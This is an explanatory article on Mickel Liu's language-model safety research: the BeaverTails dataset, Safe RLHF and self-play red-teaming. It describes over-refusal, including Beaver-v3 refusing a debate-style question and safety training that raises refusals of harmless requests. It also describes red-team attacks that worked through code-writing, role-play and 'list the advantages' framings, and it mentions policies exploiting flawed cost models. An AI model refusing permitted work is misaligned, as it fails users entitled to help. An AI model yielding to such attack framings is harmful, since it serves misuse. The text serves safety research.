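# Mickel Liu's Work on Language Model Safety: BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and Self-Play Training

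## Who is Mickel Liu, and what problem does this work address?

Mickel Liu is a machine-learning researcher who works on the safety of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liu began this work with the PKU-Alignment group at Peking University and continued it as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The work addresses the problem that the easiest way to keep a model from helping people do harm is to make it refuse many requests, which also makes it less useful.

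Liu has worked on this with others in three main projects. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset in which people judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of a model's answers separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which Liu co-authored, used judgements of this kind to train a model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presented Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025 in which a model attacks itself and learns from the attacks.

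### Career and share in the projects

Liu took a master's degree at Peking University's School of Computer Science. According to Liu's homepage, the mentors there were Yizhou Wang and Yaodong Yang, who both co-wrote BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. A profile on the recruitment site Stackforce, which is weaker evidence than Liu's own page, lists an earlier degree in chemical engineering from the University of Toronto and a year as a data analyst at the oil company Husky Energy.

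During the Peking years, Liu also interned at Baichuan, a Chinese company that builds language models, from June to October 2023, according to Stackforce. Liu helped with the public release of the company's models, including Baichuan 2, which Baichuan trained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The technical report lists Liu among its dozens of authors, but the order is alphabetical, so it doesn't show how much Liu contributed.

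Liu began a doctorate at the University of Washington in January 2024, according to Stackforce. Tim Althoff and Natasha Jaques are the advisers. Jaques founded the Social Reinforcement Learning lab in 2024 to study how AI systems can learn from people and from one another. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, Jaques had earlier developed some of the first techniques for training language models on human feedback. Stackforce also lists Liu as a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs from September 2025. Liu seems to hold that post alongside the doctorate, since a paper from August 2026 still lists the University of Washington as Liu's affiliation.

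Liu's role varies from project to project. On BeaverTails, Liu is one of three equal first authors, listed in random order with Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai. On Safe RLHF, Liu is sixth of eight authors and not among the four equal first authors, so the main credit for that algorithm belongs to others. On Self-RedTeam, Liu and Liwei Jiang are equal first authors and both are corresponding authors. The two Peking papers are closely related. Ji and colleagues call Safe RLHF the work of a "sibling project", and seven of its eight authors also worked on BeaverTails. Liu was also ninth of ten authors on OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn reward while keeping some measure of cost under a limit. Safe RLHF applies that idea to language models.

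### Two meanings of alignment

Liu lists two research interests on the homepage. One is "agent alignment with human interest", such as training language models on human feedback. The other is alignment between self-interested agents, or how collaboration and agreement can emerge among them.

Liu's earliest papers belong to the second interest and don't involve language. *MATE* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2022), on which Liu was second of six authors, presents a simulated two-dimensional world for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error at the same time and the best move for each depends on what the others do. One team consists of cameras, which stay in place but can rotate and zoom. The other team consists of vehicles, called "targets", which carry cargo between four warehouses at the corners of the map. Targets earn a fixed reward for each delivery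 plus a bounty, which shrinks with time and shrinks faster once a camera has spotted the vehicle. In the fully competitive version, the cameras' reward is the negative of the targets' reward, so the game is zero-sum.

Pan and colleagues first trained each team against opponents that followed fixed rules. A team trained this way can overfit, learning the quirks of one opponent and then failing against a new one. So they also trained the two teams against each other and measured how *exploitable* the resulting strategies were. Exploitability here is the average of what each side could gain by switching to its best possible reply while the other side stayed the same. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth one point, two players who always choose rock have an exploitability of 1, because either could switch to paper and win every round. Two players who choose at random have an exploitability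 of 0, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium.

Cameras and targets that learned by playing each other were less exploitable than those trained only against fixed opponents. But one variant of this method improved slowly. Pan and colleagues attributed this to its drawing opponents evenly from a store of past strategies, so that it faced a random, untrained strategy as often as any other. They also expressed "genuine concerns" about repressive governments using tracking technology, and condemned malicious uses of the environment.

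In MATE, the teams compete with each other while the members of each team cooperate. A 2023 project on camera drones, on which Liu was one of three equal first authors, deals with cooperation more directly. Each drone pursues its own reward, but recovering the poses of people in a moving crowd requires combining several views. The group therefore based the rewards on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each team member according to how much they contribute.

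Liu has since contributed to two papers that apply self-play to reasoning. In self-play, a model improves by playing against itself. *SPIRAL* (Bo Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; Mickel Liu is seventh of twelve authors) trained single models to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. One small model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. *SPADE* (Bo Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; Mickel Liu is eleventh of eighteen authors) had one model write its own training exercises as computer programs and then solve them. It rewarded the model for writing exercises on which a hint made a large difference to its success.

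### How RLHF works

The first interest listed on Liu's homepage is alignment with people, which relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that already writes fluently and has usually been trained on examples of good answers. They then train it further as follows.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
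2. People compare the answers and mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
4. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

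Training uses a reward model because human judgement is slow and expensive. Step 4 needs a score for every answer the language model produces, far more than any team of annotators could supply, so the reward model provides the scores instead. Any flaw in the reward model carries over into the final system.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Dai and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 and the usual choice in this field. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the answer a person preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $R$ the reward model's score. The probability of that preference is

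$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(y_w,\,x)}}{e^{R(y_w,\,x)} + e^{R(y_l,\,x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_w,\,x) - R(y_l,\,x))}}$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. This means the model predicts that people will choose the first answer about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 0 it predicts 50 times in 100, and with a gap of 3, about 95.

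Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the comparisons in the data. At a gap of 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and about 1.31 if they chose the other one, so the comparisons the model gets wrong affect the model most. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, 73 in 100, as any other pair with a gap of 1. Reward scores can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good enough. This matters little for helpfulness, but it is a problem for safety, because a developer wants to know whether an answer is safe, and the safer of two answers may still be dangerous.

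### Why a single score is awkward

The formula also allows only one sense of "better". Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and points out the legal risks, while the other fulfills the request in a complete and well-organized way. The second is more helpful, in the narrow sense of serving the request, but the first is safer. An annotator choosing the better answer must first decide how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness, and annotators will disagree about that.

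Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators prefer the refusal to the full answer. To fit this split, the reward model scores the refusal about 0.4 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. If 100 people compare two harmless cake recipes and also split 60 to 40, the gap is the same. But the people comparing recipes have a slight preference between two decent answers, while the annotators in the first case disagree about which standard to apply, and one of the answers they compared should never have appeared. The comparisons don't record this difference, so the reward model's scores don't reflect it.

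The confusion carries over into step 4. A refusal is nearly always safe, so if the annotators lean towards safety, the model can raise its score by refusing more often, and it will refuse some innocent questions. If they lean towards helpfulness, the model gains by answering the serial-killer question. Either way, the annotators' choices implicitly set the balance between the two, and a developer who wants a different balance has to change the data. Dai and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to answer can count as safe but be useless, and they warn against pressing too hard for harmlessness.

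A single score can still work if it rates refusals appropriately. Liu, Jiang and colleagues use one in their theoretical argument for Self-RedTeam, where they assume that a bare refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but low in quality. They consider this consistent with most reward models in use, which rate harm and helpfulness together. The case for two scores is therefore mostly practical and depends on what annotators can judge consistently and what developers can adjust afterwards.

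The stated aims of this work follow from this problem. Liu's public record consists mainly of jointly written papers, so these are the aims of groups. They concern training methods, not AI policy or the wider risks of AI. Ji and colleagues offered BeaverTails to support "the alignment of AI assistants towards both helpfulness and harmlessness". Dai and colleagues wanted a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", so a model that simply refused everything would not meet their aim.

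Separate scores don't fix another weakness, which is that the training prompts come from an existing collection while people who want to misuse a model keep inventing new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe the usual practice as a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers look for holes in a finished model, developers retrain it to close them, and the attackers look for others. They call for "a shift from reactive patching to proactive co-evolution", with attacker and defender learning at the same time, much as the targets and cameras did in MATE.

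## How was BeaverTails made, and what did it show?

Training one score for helpfulness and another for harm requires people to judge the two separately. As far as Ji and colleagues knew, BeaverTails was the first dataset to record these judgements as separate rankings. They presented it in 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

### From prompts to rankings

The team began with more than 28,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Most came from a red-teaming dataset that the AI company Anthropic had published, and the rest from a study of Chinese language models. Anthropic's data consists of conversations, so the team kept only the opening question of each one. The prompts average about 14 words.

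For the first release, the team chose about 7,700 of these prompts and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model from Stanford, write several answers to each. They set its temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 1.5, a high value, so that the answers would differ. Alpaca suited the purpose because, as Dai and colleagues point out, it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt.

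About 70 annotators judged the results. A labelling company, AIJet Data, chose them from roughly 200 candidates. Each had passed China's College English Test and matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time on a trial task. They worked full time for an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, when Beijing's minimum wage was $3.55.

At first the annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step. This went badly, and for two weeks the researchers rejected every batch. People disagreed about whether a wrong answer is also a harmful one, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The team therefore split the work into two stages:

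1. **Labelling.** An annotator checks one QA pair against 14 categories of harm, which range from hate speech and theft to terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. The pair gets the safety meta-label "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. **Ranking.** An annotator sees one prompt with several answers and their safety labels, and ranks the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

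According to Ji and colleagues, the change raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, the share of labels that researchers and annotators agreed on rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

### What counts as safe

The safety label applies to the question and answer together, so a harmful question can be part of a safe pair. If someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, for example, the model can remove the risk by replying that theft is illegal and can have serious consequences. A mild answer can still be unsafe if it simply agrees with a prejudiced claim in the question, because the guidelines require the answer to rebut, oppose or discourage such claims. Factual errors affect the label only when they involve safety, law or morality.

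Annotators must rank every safe answer above every unsafe one for harmlessness. This keeps the rankings consistent with the safety labels, which is important because the cost model in Safe RLHF learns from both. Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and Alpaca produces a full recipe, a bare refusal and a refusal that explains the dangers. Annotators would rank the recipe first for helpfulness, because the guidelines require them to ignore law and morality in that ranking, and last for harmlessness. They would rank the refusal with an explanation first for harmlessness, because the guidelines treat answers that offer advice, facts or legal grounds as safer than a flat refusal. This rule discourages unexplained refusals, but it also means that the harmlessness ranking partly measures helpfulness, so the two are not fully separate.

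The guidelines also tell annotators to ignore correctness when they rank helpfulness, and to prefer the more persuasive and specific of two similar answers. But the paper's main text counts accuracy as part of helpfulness. A reward model trained on such rankings could learn to score a confident but false answer above a cautious, true one.

Ji and colleagues released the data in two sizes:

| | BeaverTails-30k | BeaverTails-330k |
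|---|---|---|
| Unique prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Unique QA pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Safety-labelled entries | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Share of entries labelled safe | 42.68% | 44.64% |
| Comparisons on each measure | 30,144 | 361,903 |

The larger release has more than three times as many entries as QA pairs because an average of 3.34 annotators labelled each pair. In the smaller release, one annotator labelled each pair. The paper's experiments used only the smaller release.

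### Moderating the pair instead of the question

One use for the labels is moderation, in which software checks text before a user sees it. Ji and colleagues proposed "QA moderation", which judges the question and answer together. A filter that scores only the question will reject many questions that could have been answered safely. With QA moderation, if the first answer makes the pair unsafe, the system can have the model generate another instead of rejecting the question.

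BeaverTails tested ways of judging whether question-answer pairs were safe, using four models' answers to 140 prompts, ten for each category. The paper's trained moderator, GPT-4 and human annotators largely agreed on which pairs were safe, although GPT-4 matched the humans more closely than the trained moderator did. Two existing filters did worse. Google's Perspective API reacted to explicit words even when the answer was appropriate. OpenAI's moderation tool found no harm in Alpaca's answers in several categories, including terrorism and privacy, although humans, GPT-4 and the trained moderator all flagged at least half of those pairs. With only ten prompts per category, a single answer shifts a rate by ten percentage points, so the test is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes these filters make than of how often they make them.

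### Do separate rankings produce a better model?

The team trained Alpaca-7B in five ways and used GPT-4 to compare each trained version with the original model. The table shows the share of comparisons each trained version won.

| Training data and method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings, Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| As above, but harm scored by 14 yes-or-no classifiers (highest probability) | 74.00% | 64.50% |
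| As above, but harm scored by 14 yes-or-no classifiers (average probability) | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One mixed ranking, conventional RLHF | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Anthropic's preference data, conventional RLHF | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The model trained on separate rankings beat the one trained on a mixed ranking by about 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of a mixed ranking. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two models were also trained with different algorithms. Safe RLHF, unlike conventional RLHF, adjusts the weight on harm during training.

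The comparison with the classifiers is cleaner, because those models used the same constrained algorithm and differed only in how they measured harm. Measuring it with rankings worked much better than using the classifiers. Ji and colleagues suggest that the number of harm categories an answer falls into is a poor guide to its severity, since an answer in several categories may be no worse than an answer in one.

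There is also some evidence that the two measures capture different things. The trained reward model's helpfulness scores did not correlate significantly with the safety labels, as one would expect if annotators had followed the instruction to ignore safety when ranking helpfulness.

### Does separation make judging easier?

Dai and colleagues tested this directly by having annotators give a single overall preference, instead of two separate ones, for answers from the first round of Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the single preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately.

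The researchers' approval of the annotators' work also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. This is weaker evidence because the higher figure partly reflects the contract, under which the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample they checked. The annotators may also have had more practice at separate judgements.

Annotators of BeaverTails-330k agreed 81.68% of the time on the safety label, but only 62.39% on helpfulness rankings and 60.91% on harmlessness rankings. The ranking figures are about the same as Dai and colleagues' figure for a single preference, and not far above the 50% expected by chance in a choice between two answers.

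One possible explanation is that the larger release was harder to judge. The accuracy of the reward models gives a hint of this. Suppose annotators choose independently, and each picks the more popular of two answers with probability $p$. Two of them then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 62.39% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.75, so even a perfect model of the annotators could predict no more than about 75% of individual choices. Yet the reward model trained on the smaller release predicted 78.13% of held-out comparisons, which suggests that the annotators for that release were more consistent. This evidence is weak, because the model may have benefited from training on the same annotator's other rankings of the same answers.

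Later answers may also have been harder to label. In Dai and colleagues' first round, the cost model matched 95.62% of the safety labels, but in the next two rounds it matched about 85%. If the larger release includes answers from better-trained models, borderline cases could have lowered agreement. Ji and colleagues don't say which models wrote the additional answers.

Neither paper explains how it calculated agreement or handled ties, and neither gives a margin of error. No one has reported a single-preference rate for the larger release, and that rate might have been even lower, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Dai and colleagues' test supports the claim for one set of answers, with a gain of five to seven points, but it doesn't show that people find the separate judgements easy.

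### Weaknesses in the data

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds. The guidelines the researchers wrote also reflect a particular setting. For example, the violence and incitement category includes arson, rape and encouraging users to take part in demonstrations. A developer in another country might not want a model to learn that standard, but could not detect it from an "unsafe" label alone.

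The categories also overlap, with a correlation of 0.408 between hate speech and discrimination. Child abuse and animal abuse are rare in the data. The answers in the smaller release all come from one weak model from 2023, and the prompts mostly ask for harmful things openly, so they are a poor guide to how a stronger model behaves when an attacker disguises the request. Members of the team later reported that the high temperature also produced some garbled answers.

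*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an independent audit, looked for wrong labels with an algorithm that compares each conversation with others of similar meaning and flags a label that doesn't fit with theirs. It flagged 6.96% of the BeaverTails labels. In one case, annotators had marked a question-answer pair unsafe although the model had told the user that they couldn't legally hack Amazon for free books. The rate was 4.46% for the Safe RLHF data, and 15.11% and 12.36% for two Anthropic datasets, so BeaverTails did fairly well by comparison.

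These are estimates, because people did not check all the flagged labels. The method also assumes that similar texts deserve the same label, which is risky for QA pairs because two pairs can share a question and most of their vocabulary even when one answer is helpful and the other is a refusal.

The dataset contains many harmful answers ranked by helpfulness, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to train a harmful assistant. They condemn such misuse, and the licence allows only non-commercial use. Safety researchers have since deliberately trained models on the unsafe answers to study how further training can remove a model's safeguards and how to prevent this.

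### What the successor changed

Several members of the Peking group later built a second dataset, which *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes as a sibling of BeaverTails. Liu is not among the thirteen authors listed on the version of the paper published in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The dataset has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and three generations of Alpaca models wrote the answers.

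Each unsafe pair now also has a severity level. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm requires help from the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. The levels address a gap in BeaverTails, where the label "unsafe" covers both a swear word and a terrorist plot. The guidelines for helpfulness now make accuracy the highest priority.

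The list of harms grew from 14 categories to 19, but some still overlap. Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, higher than the 0.408 between hate speech and discrimination in BeaverTails. Child abuse, which the team had planned to cover better, no longer has its own category. A new national security category counts "discussing private reactionary topics" as a minor harm, which leaves open whose standards the labels reflect.

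The annotation process also changed because the team found that human labels varied considerably "even with extensive training". GPT-4 now suggested labels, and the 28 annotators revised them. Annotators and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the agreement rates for BeaverTails rankings, and some of the consistency may come from annotators following the same suggestions.

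Ji, Hong and colleagues also collected both separate and single preferences for the same answers and trained three Alpaca models on each kind. The models trained on separate preferences again did better. Their win rates over their starting versions were three to six points higher on helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 points higher on harmlessness, compared with gaps of about 20 and 14 points in BeaverTails. The training algorithms differed here too, so the labels alone may not explain even these smaller gaps.

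*Safe RLHF-V* later extended this design to models that handle images as well as text. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, also labels helpfulness and safety preferences separately.

Other researchers have used PKU-SafeRLHF to compare training methods. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight families on it. They tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and SafeDPO, a variant that uses the safety labels to reverse any comparison in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. Both made the models much harder to misuse but increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of answers. Identity preference optimisation caused less over-refusal but improved safety only slightly. Their own method, Suan, came close to DPO on safety without the extra refusals. All four methods started from the same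 dataset, so good labels alone don't prevent a model from refusing too much.

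## How does Safe RLHF trade helpfulness against harm, and does it work?

Safe RLHF trains two scoring models, a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings. It then trains the language model to maximize its reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. Dai and colleagues released the method in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

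### A harm score with a meaningful zero

To limit harm, Safe RLHF needs a threshold above which an answer is unacceptable. Its cost model therefore learns both to rank answers by harm and to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below.

Let $C(y, x)$ be the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In each comparison, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The penalty for one comparison is

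$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w, x) - C(y_l, x)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w, x)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l, x)\big)$$

The term containing both answers is the Bradley–Terry ranking penalty again, applied to harm. The two sign terms penalise scores on the wrong side of zero. If an unsafe answer scores +2 and a safe one −1, the ranking penalty is 0.05, the sign penalties are 0.13 and 0.31, and the total is 0.49. If both scores rise by 3, the ranking penalty doesn't change because the gap is the same, but the safe answer now scores +2 and the total rises to 2.18.

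The sign terms come from the same Bradley–Terry formula as the ranking term. They compare each answer with a hypothetical one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero. An unsafe answer should rank as more harmful than the hypothetical one, and the formula gives the probability of that as $\sigma(C - 0)$, or $\sigma(C)$. A safe answer should rank as less harmful, with probability $\sigma(-C)$. Each safety label therefore adds a comparison without anyone having to write a second answer.

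Dai and colleagues also trained a cost model without the sign terms. It predicted 69.5% of the harm rankings but only 55.4% of the safety labels, not far above chance. With the sign terms, the first-round model predicted 74.47% of the rankings and 95.62% of the labels, so training on the labels seems to have helped it predict the rankings too.

### From a rule for every answer to a limit on the average

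Ideally, training would find the model with the highest average reward among those that never give a harmful answer:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y, x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y, x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts and answers. Training can't enforce this rule directly, because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, it covers every possible answer, and training samples only a few of them. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average:

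$$J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(y, x)] + d \le 0$$

The average cost must be $-d$ or lower, so a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The team used $d = 0$ in the first round of training and $d = 3$ in the next two.

To train under this limit, they used the Lagrangian method, which turns a limit into an adjustable penalty. With $J_R$ as the average reward, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R + \lambda J_C\big]$$

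The multiplier λ acts as a price on harm. When the model breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive, so maximising the expression pushes λ up. When the model meets the limit with room to spare, $J_C$ is negative and λ falls. A higher λ makes the model give up more reward to lower its cost. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
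2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise reward minus λ times cost. It divides the result by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large λ doesn't produce oversized steps. At λ = 0.5, reward gets two-thirds of the weight and cost gets one-third.
3. The training program updates λ, using a moving average of recent costs.

Another penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and training on Alpaca's original examples helps preserve its general abilities.

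The rule for updating λ is

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda J_C$$

where α controls the speed of adjustment. The second round began with λ = 0.5, α = 0.04 and $d = 3$. If the average cost is −1, then $J_C = 2$ and the logarithm rises by 0.04, which takes λ to about 0.520. If the average cost is −5, then $J_C = -2$ and λ falls to about 0.480. These steps are small but they add up: if the average cost stayed at −1, λ would double in 13 updates. Working with the logarithm also keeps λ above zero.

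### The 2023 experiment

In 2023, Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this training and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected three to six answers per prompt, had annotators label and rank them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also red-teamed the latest model by hand, adding 464 prompts in round two and 636 in round three.

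Many of the successful attacks exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions. Beaver-v1 gave no harmful answer when the researchers asked it directly to judge government officials by race, but it wrote a program that did so. Other attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Sometimes the model refused and gave harmful information in the same answer.

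The team assembled its own test prompts, including a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings, which were devised to rank chess players.

| Gain from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, in Elo points | Human judges | GPT-4 |
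|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 363.86 | 244.91 |
| Harmlessness | 237.98 | 268.31 |

On the standard Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. A model that refused everything probably wouldn't gain so much on helpfulness. But crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final safety labels, so the 2.45% rate of harmful responses partly measures how well the model learned their standard.

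Dai and colleagues didn't report how often Beaver-v3 refused harmless requests, but one of their examples suggests that it sometimes did. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 complied, and the researchers counted its answer as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused, although a student preparing for a debate might ask the same thing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the released Beaver models in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* and found that they tended to give evasive answers or refuse.

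### Does adjusting the weight help?

A simpler method is to keep the weight on harm fixed throughout training. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the models still improved less than with Safe RLHF.

The paper also compares Safe RLHF with two other alternatives. Conventional RLHF, trained on a single overall preference for the same first-round answers, made the model clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost also improved harmlessness much less, which fits the BeaverTails result for classifiers. All these tests measured how often each model beat Alpaca-7B, but the paper doesn't specify whether people or GPT-4 judged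 the answers.

The fixed-weight test doesn't show whether adjusting λ during training itself helps or whether λ reached a good value that the team didn't test as a fixed weight, such as 3. With Safe RLHF, a developer doesn't have to search for that weight but still has to choose a limit, and the team changed theirs from 0 to −3 after the first round.

### A safe average can hide a dangerous answer

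Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, so the model meets the first-round limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. It would fail the stricter limit of −3, but it would meet that limit with nine answers at −5 and one at +10, which average −3.5. Very safe answers to some questions can therefore make up for a dangerous answer to another. λ then falls because the model has met the limit.

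One remedy is to limit the worst outcomes directly. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines conditional value-at-risk as the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes. The worst tenth of the ten answers above is a single answer, so the average is +10, far over a limit of zero.

Zhang and colleagues applied measures of this kind to language models in December 2025. Their method, risk-aware stepwise alignment, assesses risk at every token, so training can discourage an opening that might lead to a rare but severe harm. It trains the model first for helpfulness and then for safety, using comparisons directly, as DPO does, without continually updating λ. Yaodong Yang, a co-author of Safe RLHF, also worked on it.

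With the AI model DeepSeek-R1 as judge, the new method did better overall than the released Beaver models on 129 ordinary requests and 83 attack prompts. Its harmlessness scores also varied less. But 83 prompts are too few to measure rare harms. If a model gave a disastrous answer once in a thousand prompts, a test of this size would miss it about 92% of the time.

The group also tested longer conversations, using 569 recorded interactions and a different starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The version that used conditional value-at-risk correctly identified 81% of the unsafe cases but only 49.07% of the safe ones, compared with 64% and 39.72% for the starting model. This comparison did not include Safe RLHF.

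In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proposed comparing the full range of a model's harm scores with a reference model's, from the worst answers through the middling ones to the best. They report that this made models more harmless than Safe RLHF did, with competitive helpfulness, and that the advantage held on attack prompts from outside the training data.

However, their training target adds up only the points at which the new model does better, so it can miss a dangerous answer. Suppose all ten of the reference model's answers have a cost of 0, and the new model gives the nine answers at −2 and the one at +10. The improvements average 1.8 across the ten answers, and the answer at +10 doesn't lower that score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a high total doesn't by itself prove that costs have fallen across the whole range.

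### Is the average really within the limit?

Safe RLHF also estimates the average cost from a sample, so a model that seems to meet the limit in training may not meet it on new prompts. To guard against this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the limit harder to meet during training by adding a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. They then test the finished model on held-back prompts and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the procedure returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

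If the method's assumptions hold, the chance that it returns a model that breaks the limit is no higher than a figure the developer chooses. With that figure set at 10%, the team ran 30 trials on a small model and saw no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, 30 trials would all succeed about 4% of the time, so the result supports the 10% bound but not a much lower one. In a separate test of five limits, with one run at each, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

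GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. The remaining cases in both comparisons were ties.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, and only while users keep sending the same kinds of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also trained their cost model on rankings alone, so their zero point is weaker than Safe RLHF's and need not mark the border between safe and unsafe responses. Both methods in their experiments used this cost model, so the comparison doesn't test Safe RLHF as originally designed.

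### When the cost model is wrong

The limit on cost is only reliable if the cost model is accurate. In the second and third rounds of the Beaver experiment, the cost model's output did not match about one safety label in seven. Training can make such errors worse, because the language model may learn to score well without becoming safer. Dai and colleagues therefore checked versions from different points in training, partly by human evaluation, and chose one from before this happened.

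Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it scored a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, although the refusal called the idea "dangerous and unethical". They also argue that rankings can outweigh the safety labels, since five answers have five labels but produce ten comparisons. This argument looks weaker because the published formula includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so five answers produce twenty label terms, two for each comparison.

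Their alternative uses a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Human judges preferred its answers in about 60% of comparisons. Classifiers did poorly in the Beaver experiment, but Pandit and colleagues used a newer base model and their own curated data, so the quality of the classifier may explain the difference. Despite its name, the method also limits only the average. Its mathematical guarantee requires a large enough penalty, but the team used a moderate one without calculating the required size.

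Another approach is to do without learned reward and cost models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Qiang Liu, Kline and Wei, April 2026) presents two algorithms that use people's judgements directly at each training step. People compare pairs of interactions for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also say whether single interactions are acceptable. The algorithms use these answers to update both the model and λ.

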